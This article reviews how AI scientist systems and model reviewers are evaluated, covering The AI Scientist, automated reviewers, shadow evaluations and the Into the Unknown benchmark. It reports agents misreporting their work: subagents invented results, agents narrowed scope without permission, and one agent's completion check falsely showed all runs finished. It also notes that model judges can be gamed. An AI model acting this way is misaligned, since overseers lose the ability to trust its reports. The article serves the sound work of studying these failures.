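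*Nature* published the team's account of the system in March 2026. The journal is much more selective than the venue that reviewed the machine's own paper, but it accepted an article that people had written about the system, so its decision doesn't show that the machine's paper met a higher standard.

People also helped to choose what the reviewers saw. According to the longer version of the article, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), the three submissions came from 161 ideas, 30 attempts at experiments and 37 drafts. The team picked ideas that suited the workshop, checked that the code did what the paper described, and rejected badly formatted drafts, but edited nothing. As the team points out, the same three papers would have existed without this filtering, but the reviewers would also have received many weaker ones. The experiment therefore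 shows that the system can produce a passing paper, but it doesn't measure how often the system does so.

Even after this selection, one success in three is unremarkable. If three papers each had a 70% chance of passing, the workshop's average, at least one would pass 97% of the time and at least two 78% of the time.

### A model as reviewer and area chair

The team built the Automated Reviewer to grade more papers than any workshop would take. It uses o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and follows the guidelines that NeurIPS gives its human reviewers. The model reads the text of a paper, scores its soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality, lists its strengths and weaknesses, and recommends acceptance or rejection. It writes five independent reviews of each paper this way, then combines them into one verdict in the role of area chair. At a conference, the area chair is the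 senior researcher who reads a paper's reviews and decides whether to accept it. The Automated Reviewer doesn't search the literature, so it judges novelty from what the model learned in training.

The team compared these verdicts with ICLR's real decisions. Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because conferences reject most papers. On the team's sample from 2017 to 2024, a reviewer that rejected everything would be right 65% of the time, exactly as often as the Automated Reviewer. The team therefore emphasises a measure that gives equal weight to both kinds of paper:

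balanced accuracy = (share of accepted papers it accepts + share of rejected papers it rejects) ÷ 2

For a human comparison, the team used a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same papers. The team treated one committee's decisions as correct and scored the other's against them.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | Rejected papers it accepts | Accepted papers it rejects |
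|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 52% | 17% |
| Rejecting everything, ICLR 2025 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0% | 100% |

The 2025 papers matter most because they appeared after the model's training data ended. On these, the Automated Reviewer has the same balanced accuracy as the human committee, and Lu and colleagues conclude that it performs as well as people. But the two tend to make opposite mistakes. The human committee accepted 48% of the papers it should have accepted and rejected 83% of those it should have rejected. For the Automated Reviewer, the figures are 83% and 48%.

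This difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what a pass is worth. Take 1,000 papers of which a conference accepts 320. At the rates in the table, the Automated Reviewer would pass about 620 of them, and the conference would have accepted only 43% of those. A second human committee would pass about 270, of which the conference would have accepted 57%. (The comparison is rough, since the human and machine figures come from different conferences.)

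The Automated Reviewer's strictness is also easy to change. In one of Yamada and colleagues' tests, an instruction to reject when uncertain cut wrongful acceptances from 45% to 18% but raised wrongful rejections from 15% to 41%, so balanced accuracy barely changed. With its usual prompt, the Automated Reviewer scored all three workshop papers below the acceptance threshold. After the team adjusted the prompt to a workshop's standards, it passed one, which was the one human reviewers had favoured. That is encouraging, but three papers are too few to show that the new setting is right.

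The team then used the Automated Reviewer to measure progress. Papers written with newer models scored higher, as did papers whose experiments had a larger computing budget. These trends may well be real, but the team had validated the reviewer on human-written papers, and a system could learn to write papers that o4-mini rates highly without doing better research.

### When two committees read the same paper

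Human review is an unreliable standard for judging research. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested its review process by sending some submissions (about 10% in 2021) to two independent committees. According to the summary in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again.

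NeurIPS accepted 22.7% of the papers in its 2021 experiment. Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35%, of them. The real committees disagreed on 23%, which is better than chance but closer to chance than to zero. Without the borderline papers, disagreement fell to 16%.

Leaving out withdrawn papers, the decisions were as follows:

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
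|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 462 |

The second committee rejected 107 (52%) of the 206 papers that the first had accepted. The committees did share a standard, because the second accepted 48% of the papers that the first had accepted but only 17% of those that the first had rejected. A committee's decision therefore gives some information about a paper, but not much.

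Reviewers also check less than outsiders might expect. NeurIPS asks them to examine a paper's main arguments, not to verify every line, and because submissions have grown rapidly, many papers go to reviewers who are inexperienced or work in other areas. Some reviewers may not read the papers themselves. Pangram, a company that makes software for detecting AI text, estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated, against the conference's rules. If that estimate is roughly right, language models already do some of the judging in blind tests meant for human reviewers.

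Noisy decisions are especially easy to exploit when papers are cheap to write. Suppose a company's system produces papers that are only as good as the ones the first NeurIPS committee rejected. Each would have a 17% chance of being accepted by another committee. If the company submitted ten, it would have about an 85% chance of at least one acceptance. It could then announce that acceptance without mentioning the rejections. An early version of The AI Scientist produced papers for about $10 to $15 each, so the ten might cost $150. Human researchers can also submit many papers, but each one usually takes them months of work.

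An acceptance is hard to interpret without knowing how many papers were submitted. Sakana's team made its acceptance easier to interpret by reporting all three results and submitting nowhere else. Intology reported that a paper from its AI system, Zochi, was accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology with a higher bar than a workshop. But people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers, and a single acceptance can't show how often the system succeeds.

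### Three model reviewers and four AI scientists

Researchers can use model reviewers to compare whole systems on the same topics. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) ran four systems on 15 research proposals. The systems were CycleResearcher, Data-to-Paper (which starts from a dataset instead of a question), and both versions of The AI Scientist. The proposals came from a fifth system, FARS, which had already written its own paper on each. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then rated all 75 papers from 1 to 5.

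| System | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARS | 2.14 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| CycleResearcher | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Data-to-Paper | 1.87 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| The AI Scientist, version 1 | 1.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Gemini's and Claude's scores had a rank correlation of 0.907, which Ravideshik and Kejriwal take as evidence that automated review is reliable. But almost all of this agreement comes from the gap between FARS and the other four systems. Claude gave the lowest possible score to all 60 papers from those four systems, and Gemini gave it to 59 of them, while both gave most of the FARS papers a 2 or a 3. Among the 15 FARS papers alone, the correlation works out at only about 0.17. Both models scored FARS higher overall, but their scores show little agreement on which of its papers are best and can't rank the other four systems.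 GPT-5.4's scores correlated much less with either model's, at about 0.32 over all 75 papers.

The comparison also wasn't quite fair, because FARS had chosen the topics and the other four systems ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. For both versions of The AI Scientist, a language model had combined three papers into each entry. FARS may still be the best of the five, and the reviewers' comments support that. They described its methods as concrete and criticized the others for leaving central parts of theirs undeveloped. But no human rated any of the papers, so the study can't show whether these models grade well.

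### Papers with known errors

A more direct way to test a reviewer is to give it papers with known errors and see whether it finds them. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) did this with SPOT, whose 91 acknowledged errors each led to a correction or retraction. In spring 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the known errors (its recall), and 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one (its precision). Results depended heavily on the type of error. With four attempts at each paper, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44.4% of the duplicated figures.

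The precision figure is less reliable than the recall figure, because SPOT counts any error a model reports as a false alarm if it isn't on the benchmark's list. SPOT usually lists only one error per paper, and a paper bad enough to retract may well have others. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro spotted an unlisted unit mistake that experts also noticed. The paper gave a material's surface area in square centimetres per gram instead of square metres per gram, which made it 10,000 times too small.

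Son and colleagues consider such cases very unlikely, since this was the only one they saw. But even a small share of them would noticeably raise o3's precision. The published rates imply that o3 found about 19 of the known errors per run and made roughly 300 other reports. If a tenth of those 300 were right, its precision would be about 15% instead of 6%, though most of its reports would still be wrong.

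Another approach is to insert errors into papers. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5, pick out the central claims of papers from ICML 2025 and rewrite passages so that a claim no longer held. People checked 118 of the altered papers and judged 110 of the errors valid. The benchmark has 713 altered papers. The model being tested reads each one and lists up to ten passages that may contain the error, with the most serious first. GPT 5 did best, with the error in its first three passages 19.2% of the time and in its first ten 39.1% of the time. With ten passages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the error 21.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.8%.

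These detection rates would be higher for ordinary mistakes, because the benchmark leaves out the easy ones. GPT 5 wrote 9,154 errors, of which 632 passed the filters. The filters removed most of the others because GPT 5 judged them too easy or a fresh copy of it found them. The results show that models miss many subtle errors, but the 60% miss rate doesn't apply to errors in general.

Both benchmarks tell the model to look for errors, whereas an automated reviewer has to write a general review. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) tests whether errors affect such reviews at all. Dycke and Gurevych made 931 altered copies of 133 accepted papers. In some, they broke the paper's logic, for example by changing a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807 so that it no longer supported the conclusion, or by turning a correlation into a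 causal claim. In the others, they changed only surface features, such as spelling or layout. A good reviewer should respond only to the broken logic.

None of the 12 automated reviewers reliably detected broken logic. The researchers compared how much each review discussed soundness, how positive it was and what overall score it gave, and broken logic had no significantly greater effect on any of these than a change of spelling or layout. The method could have detected a difference, because it easily picked out a simulated reviewer that the researchers had told to mention the flaw and lower its score. Changes of spelling or layout alone also altered much of what the reviews said. Even for the most stable reviewer, the points raised before and after such a change overlapped by only 57%.

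This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to use model reviews as grades, but it has limits. The strongest model tested was GPT-4.1, which is now well out of date. Many of the edits were small, and the experiment had no human reviewers, who might also have missed a changed digit in a table. The altered papers are public, so repeating the test on current models would cost little.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that models have become much better at finding errors when asked to look for them. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) splits a paper into sections, uses more compute on the difficult ones, then merges its findings and checks them with a web search. Jayaram and colleagues tested it on 29 of SPOT's errors in equations and proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single pass, and PAT, running on the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

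The jump from 21.1% is smaller than it looks, because that figure covered every type of error in SPOT, whereas PAT was tested only on the type that o3 already handled best, with a grader that accepted any logically equivalent description. Some of the retraction notices may also have been in the newer model's training data. Still, finding 26 of 29 errors that the papers' authors had missed is impressive. Jayaram and colleagues don't report precision, so it isn't clear how many false alarms a reader would have to sort through to find those errors.

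Finding errors is also only part of reviewing. Xi and colleagues summarise earlier studies of model reviewers, most from 2024 and 2025, which found that the models tended to be too positive, to neglect novelty in favour of technical details, and to make comments that could apply to almost any paper. The models also favoured well-known authors and were easy for authors to manipulate. This last weakness is the most serious for a benchmark, because developers can tune an AI scientist against a model judge thousands of times before the official test. Human judges have biases too. In one trial, people who rated reviews gave too much weight to style.

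### Averaging, calibration and feedback

Defenders of review can accept most of this evidence and still have good replies. One is that averaging verdicts over many papers reduces the noise, and an AI scientist can write a hundred. If 30 of them pass, the standard error of the pass rate is under five percentage points, compared with 26 for a system with the same true rate and only three papers. The model judge that Hwang and colleagues studied likewise ranked systems more accurately than it ranked individual reports.

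Averaging doesn't remove consistent bias, though, and five reviews by one model are likely to miss the same flaws. The evidence that combining reviews helps is also thin. In Yamada and colleagues' tests, five combined reviews had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.72 for one, but three combined reviews had 0.66, and the margins of error were about 0.1. Averaging over human reviewers would be better, but evaluating a hundred papers per system would require hundreds of reviews from people who are already overloaded.

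One argument for model judges is that they don't have to be perfect if their developers know how they compare with people. A judge that accepts too many papers can be made stricter, as the Automated Reviewer's developers showed. But past decisions are the wrong thing to calibrate against if the aim is to find out whether papers are correct, because they record what committees liked, and the committees often disagreed. Zhang and colleagues stress that calibration holds only for the property tested. A judge that predicts ICLR's decisions may be no good at spotting invented results, which are probably more common in machine-written papers than in the human ones used to calibrate it. A better check would be to have experts review a random sample of the machine-written papers and compare their verdicts with the model's. The AI Scientist's workshop experiment did something similar, but with only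 three papers, which weren't a random sample.

The most convincing reply is to treat reviews as feedback, not verdicts. A false alarm then wastes some of an author's time, and a missed error leaves the paper no worse than before. PAT has already reviewed more than 4,700 submissions this way for ICML 2026 and STOC 2026, a conference on theoretical computer science. Only the authors saw its reviews. Over 90% of those who answered a survey found them mostly or very helpful. At ICML, 35% said that PAT had found a significant error in their theory that took over an hour to fix, and 31% ran new experiments because of its comments. One author described a simple bug that had "evaded us for months". Fixing it meant changing or adding seven or eight pages.

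The survey had 857 responses, so most authors' opinions are unknown, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to reply. Only 56% of STOC respondents and 65% of ICML respondents thought the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Feedback this unreliable is tolerable as advice to an expert who can recognise a mistaken objection, but it would be a poor basis for a grade.

Feedback also can't replace measurement, and can make it harder. Jayaram and colleagues warn that authors who use feedback tools may remove the obvious flaws from a weak paper and make it look stronger than it is. An AI scientist that revises its paper until it gets a good review from a model raises the same problem, so whoever grades the result should use a different reviewer.

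Good advice also does not guarantee a good paper. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* put their drafts through dozens of rounds of AI review. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the objections that human experts later made. The agents mostly added caveats to their existing findings and carried on in the same direction.

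## The case for grading by the scientists who posed the question

Conference reviewers often have a few hours for a paper on a question they have never studied, which is probably one reason the two NeurIPS committees disagreed so often. The scientists who posed a question may have spent months on it. They know the earlier work and the approaches that fail, so they can judge somebody else's answer in much more depth. And if they haven't published their own answer, an AI system can't have memorised it and can't look it up.

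In August 2026, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In their test, called a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. As in peer review, the question can be as open-ended as the original research. The test also resembles how a lab might use AI researchers, where a scientist hands over a project and then decides whether the result is useful.

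### Two questions and six days

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, which the team calls Personas, examined whether researchers can split a language model's stable patterns of behaviour into separate traits and control each trait by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The second was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. These models can become less accurate when new data differ from the examples they were given, and users may not notice until the right answers arrive much later. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data merely look different.

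The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. Each had internet access, $3,000 of model credits and further credits for graphics processors. The team set a five-day deadline, then added a sixth day because the agents had submitted drafts with plans for more experiments.

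An author of each original paper then filled in a NeurIPS review form:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The TabPFN review shows what months of work on a question can add. The agent had tested several signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, knew from experience that the tested signals don't work, and so could accept the result while calling the conclusion "a huge leap". Nguyen also recognised that the alarm the agent recommended was either a copy of one published method or a fraction of another, which a reviewer from a different area could easily have missed.

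### Where the agents went wrong

The team identified five kinds of failure in the agents' logs. The agents had poor judgment about what a publishable paper needs, and tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They were uncreative when an experiment fell short, and tended to narrow their claims when they needed a stronger test. They also failed to backtrack. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had 110 hours left before the original deadline.

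The other two failures look more like bad project management. The agents had little sense of their resources. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent, and the Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The agents also drifted from their instructions as the days passed. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

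To check whether Opus 4.8 or OpenClaw had caused the first agent's failure, the team gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found a dataset that had shifted in the real world, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial shifts. But its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new. The team reports no score from the original authors for this paper, so the repeat is evidence of how agents fail but doesn't show what grade they would get.

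### What went right

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing graphics processors and sent drafts for outside review, with very little human help. Neither agent got stuck in a loop of errors, though nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the team's question about this beforehand had expected it to happen.

The agents also reported their results honestly in the final papers. Subagents (copies of the model that handled parts of the work) invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The original authors were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The Personas paper even had a small finding of interest. Training a model on narrow examples of harmful answers can make it misbehave more widely, but the agent found that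 training it only on the style of such answers did not.

The agents' own reviews were also partly useful. One subagent saw only the finished paper and reviewed it as a referee would. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper for its authors, complained that its traits looked hand-picked, and the subagent had used the same word. But the subagent listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agent treated them all as about equally important. The subagent was also too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

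If AI reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could train agents against their reviews and would need far fewer experts. This experiment can't show whether AI reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

### Writing the standard down first

A shadow evaluation needs a new expert review for every paper an agent writes. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead has the experts set out their standards once, before any agent starts.

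Ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. About half are exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate before its output fails, so an agent has no single number to improve.

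Each scientist also stated the conditions that a successful follow-up would have to meet. Claude Opus 5 turned these into a task description and two rubrics, and the scientists corrected the drafts line by line, making 112 edits. One draft required an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions, so a grader would have to guess how many were enough. The corrected version requires at least four, and on each the new method has to match the existing methods' final accuracy with no more than half of the measurements.

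The integrity rubric covers faults that would make any result untrustworthy, such as numbers that don't match the logs. The direction-specific rubric covers what the scientist wants from this particular follow-up. The agent can read all the conditions in advance, and it also gets the original paper with its code and data. It then submits a paper, code and logs, which have to pass three gates:

- Integrity: the submission meets every criterion in the integrity rubric.
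- Completeness: it contains all the required files and records.
- Sufficiency: it meets the scientist's conditions for success.

For each gate, the grader calculates

share passed = criteria passed ÷ all criteria for that gate

A submission passes the gate only if this share is exactly 1, and it is valid only if it passes all three gates. The benchmark's main score is the share of an agent's submissions that are valid. GPT-6 Astra grades every submission four times, and a criterion counts as passed if it passes in at least three of those gradings.

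These rules are strict. If a gate had 20 criteria and an agent had an independent 84% chance of meeting each one, it would pass only about 3% of the time.

### No valid submission in 135

Nine agents attempted all 15 follow-ups, with no time limit. The first two columns of figures are averages over single criteria, and the last three count submissions:

| Agent | Integrity criteria met (%) | Direction-specific criteria met (%) | Passed integrity (of 15) | Passed completeness (of 15) | Passed sufficiency (of 15) |
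|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8 | 83.6 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7 | 74.9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5 | 71.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5 | 66.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3 | 60.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4 | 52.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7 | 51.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 44.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

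No submission passed all three gates. Only 21 passed the integrity gate, all from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) re-examines why the other 114 failed it.

The zeros in the last column make the agents look worse at science than they were. Every submission failed at least one criterion of the direction-specific rubric, but the most common fault was a missing or inadequate file or record, such as a plan dated before the experiments began. That fault appeared in 128 of the 135 submissions, while only 83 missed a scientific target set by the scientist. If meeting 90% of the criteria had been enough, 12 submissions would have passed the sufficiency gate, four of them by GPT-6 Astra. The results are good evidence that none of these agents can yet finish such a project unsupervised, but weaker evidence that their scientific work was poor.

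The agents behaved much like those in the shadow evaluations. The researchers read the logs of 64 submissions and found that the agent checked its own work too leniently in 58. In 34, it noticed an unmet requirement but reported it as a limitation or settled for a poorer solution, and in 21 it reduced the scope of the task without permission. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched the runs. It then based its completion check on that program's list instead of the plan, so the check reported that all 41 runs had finished.

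### What the grading costs

The agents took about 1,943 hours to produce the 135 submissions, or roughly 14 hours each, and the judge took about 63 hours to grade them, or roughly 28 minutes each. These figures exclude the time that ten scientists spent proposing directions, stating conditions and correcting rubrics, which was probably the most expensive part. But Lee and colleagues can reuse the rubrics, so testing a tenth agent would require no additional time from the scientists.

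The expert time needed for shadow evaluations doesn't fall in this way. A careful review can take days, and nine agents with 15 questions each would need 135 reviews. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that the team also spent more than a hundred hours reading logs. The logs revealed the five failure modes, which may be more useful to a developer than the scores.

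### Checking a report statement by statement

Experts can also grade a report one claim at a time. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Kosmos* to get the 79.4% accuracy figure for the AI scientist Kosmos. Scientists ran their own analysis or searched the literature, then marked each of the 102 statements as supported or refuted. They did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited.

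The overall figure combines kinds of statement with very different levels of support. The scientists supported 85.5% of statements based on data analysis and 82.1% of those based on the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted or combined results. These percentages fit counts of 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19, so the last one is very uncertain. It still matters, because readers usually want a report for its interpretations. Mitchener and colleagues think that Kosmos tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific value.

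The audit may slightly overstate Kosmos's accuracy. If an evaluator was unsure about a statement because it was badly worded, the team clarified it and asked again, but an ordinary reader can't get that clarification. The audit also measured only whether statements were true, not whether Kosmos had chosen worthwhile analyses.

These evaluators hadn't posed the questions, but the scientists who posed them judged some of the work too. In one case, a laboratory gave Kosmos its unpublished data on why cooling protects the brains of mice. Kosmos reached the same conclusion as the laboratory, that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and nine of the 15 molecules it ranked as most affected were also in the laboratory's top 15. This went far better than either shadow evaluation, but the task was much easier because the experiment was over and the data were clean.

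Collaborating research groups estimated how long the work done in a full Kosmos run, which lasts up to 12 hours, would have taken them. Their seven estimates averaged about 6.1 months. A calculation that assumes a time for each paper Kosmos read and each analysis it ran gives about 4.1 months. Several of the scientists who supplied data also co-wrote the Kosmos paper, so any bias was probably in the system's favour.

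### How much two rejections can show

Two papers are a very small sample. Before the experiment, the median forecast among the team's collaborators was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that forecast was exactly right for both papers, both would still fail 49% of the time, so the rejections alone give little reason to revise it. The team replies that the papers weren't close to acceptance, and that the same failures appeared in all five of its runs, including two early trials with a weaker set-up. This is a fair reply, and the logs should probably be given more weight than the scores.

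*Into the Unknown* has stronger evidence for its zero scores. An agent with a true success rate of 18% would have only about a 5% chance of failing 15 times in a row, so each agent's true rate is probably lower. But all the follow-ups are computational and most relate to the work of a few laboratories, so the rate may be quite different for other research.

The software around the model may also have caused some of the failures. Cong Lu, who helped create The AI Scientist, thinks the shadow evaluations gave the agents too few guardrails and that a tighter system would easily fix some of their problems, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a translation of a *Nature* news story. That is plausible for page limits and budgets, which a program can enforce. It's less clear that guardrails would stop an agent from drawing sweeping conclusions from small experiments. After the early trials,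 the team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the software, but the model made broad changes based on a single run and didn't solve the main problems. According to Huxiu, the team is still working on the software, testing better models and collecting more papers.

### Graders with their own answer

The graders in the shadow evaluations knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. This seems to have affected what they looked for. In a comment not meant for the formal review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". But Africa kept that complaint separate and gave the agent's paper 3 out of 4 for originality.

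The team argues that the papers were too poor for bias to have changed the verdict. It has released the reviews and invited other experts to judge the Personas paper. The argument is convincing for these two papers, since many of the criticisms don't depend on taste and also appear in the AI reviews. It would be much less convincing for a borderline paper, and agents will produce more of those as they improve.

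Some core members of the team that ran the test are well known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and one of them, Stephan Rabanser, co-wrote the original TabPFN paper. The team discloses this, and several of its collaborators disagree with the core members' views. In future, Kapoor and Narayanan want to bring "adversarial collaborators" into the core team.

A human comparison would help more. The organisers could give the same question and the same six days to researchers who hadn't seen the original paper, then have the paper's authors grade both attempts without knowing which was the agent's. Neither study included human attempts. The original authors had far longer than six days and used much more computing power, so it's hard to tell how well a competent person would have scored under the agents' limits.

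### Conditions that nobody has met

Writing the conditions down in advance protects against graders who change their standards after seeing the result, but it also narrows what the benchmark tests. In *Into the Unknown*, the scientist chooses the direction, fixes parts of the method and defines success, so the agent never has to decide what is worth studying. Lee and colleagues defend this as a way to separate the ability to choose a question from the ability to investigate it. If the agent chose its own question, a weak paper might be due to a bad idea or bad execution, whereas here it can only be due to bad execution.

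A failed follow-up might also mean that the scientist's idea was bad. Nobody has carried out these follow-ups, so nobody knows whether all the conditions are achievable. One direction requires a better version of a component in a quantum algorithm, and if no such version exists, even an excellent researcher would fail the sufficiency gate. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol tried for a long time to improve a model of the forces between atoms, missed the target, and reported this in its paper. The researchers count this as giving up too early, and they may be right, but an honest negative result would look much the same. This is less of a problem for the shadow evaluations, because the original authors had already written a paper on each question, so the graders at least knew how far one team had got.

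### Handing the rubric to a model

The scientists wrote the conditions, but GPT-6 Astra graded whether each submission met them. To test this grading, Lee and colleagues gave scientists three AI-written follow-ups to their own papers, without saying which agent had written which. They split the scientists' comments into single criticisms and checked whether the rubric covered each one and whether GPT-6 Astra's grading agreed with it.

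| Subject of the criticism | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the follow-up direction | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The perfect score in the first row does not rule out a judge that is too harsh, because the comparison starts from what the experts criticised and can reveal only a judge that is too lenient. In the last row, the rubric and judge together captured only about 48% of the criticisms (75% × 64%). One expert complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The judge had given the same paper high marks for engaging with the literature, because the paper compared its method with many others. The researchers accept this limit and say that judging scientific merit still requires experts.

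The judge was fairly consistent, with all four of its runs giving the same integrity verdict on 86.5% of the 52 submissions in a separate test. But consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found that a model judge on customer-service tasks repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's reference scoring only 56.2%.

GPT-6 Astra was also the top-scoring agent, so it graded its own papers. The experts in the validation study read papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but none by GPT-6 Astra, so their comments can't show whether the judge favoured its own papers. Its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 on the direction-specific criteria was under four points, which a slight bias could explain.

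### Newer models

Newer models have replaced both of those in the shadow evaluations. Claude Opus 4.8 was followed by Opus 5 and then Opus 5.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol by the stronger GPT-6 Astra. *Into the Unknown* tested all of these, though newer versions of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 have come out since. Opus 4.8 met 60% of the direction-specific criteria and Opus 5.5 met 80%, so a shadow evaluation of current models might well produce better papers. The share of integrity criteria met rose more, from 65% to 90%, but 11 of Opus 5.5's 15 submissions still failed the integrity gate.

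## The case for recording each study as linked claims and evidence

Even when an AI scientist submits its code and logs with its paper, a grader still has to work out which run supports which sentence. Supporters of structured records argue that prose hides these links. They want researchers to publish each study with the links recorded, so that a person or a program can test one claim without first reconstructing the whole argument.

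The idea is older than AI scientists. Nanopublications, proposed around 2010, package a single scientific statement with its provenance in machine-readable form. Ma thinks such formats stalled because authors got nothing for the extra work. Now AI agents can do much of that work, and checking has become the scarce part of science.

Structured knowledge is content stored as typed items and relations that a program can query. Three designs from 2026 apply it to whole studies. Blueprints record how the parts of an argument connect. Agent-native research artifacts add the code, data and history behind the argument. ARATest turns individual claims into tests that a program can run. The invented study of long documents shows what can be checked with each design.

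### The argument as a graph

A blueprint is a graph stored in one file. Its nodes include the claims, evidence and assumptions that make up the argument, as well as definitions and open questions. A reviewer can attach an objection, called a "risk", to a particular claim. If several premises support a conclusion only when taken together, a "synthesis" node records the reasoning that joins them. Each link between nodes has a type, such as "supports", "contradicts" or "addresses", and each node has a status.

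The long-document study might look like this:

- Claim: language models use a fact less reliably when it is in the middle of a long document. Status: supported.
- Evidence: accuracy was 90% with the fact at the beginning or end, and 72% with it in the middle. Status: verified.
- Assumption: the models received the whole of every document. Status: given.
- Definition: a long document is an encyclopedia article of more than 5,000 words. Status: stated.

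The evidence supports the claim only if the assumption is true, so both lead into a synthesis node, which supports the claim.

A program can check the structure of this graph. Ma's prototype has about a dozen rules, which produce warnings if, for example, a claim marked "supported" has nothing supporting it or two claims support each other. A reviewer who suspects that the software shortened some documents can attach that risk to the claim without reading the rest of the paper. The author then has to answer it or lower the claim's status.

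But the graph can't show whether the models received whole documents. If the author had left that assumption out, no rule would have flagged the omission. The statuses are also only the author's opinions, whereas in the Lean proof-planning tool that Ma took as a model, the proof checker determines them.

### Adding the code, the data and the dead ends

Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, propose a more complete package, the agent-native research artifact. It is a folder with four layers:

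- Reasoning: the claims, the concepts and the plan of each experiment.
- Code: the programs, with every setting explained, and the software and hardware they need.
- History: a branching record of questions, decisions, experiments, changes of direction and dead ends.
- Evidence: the raw results and logs.

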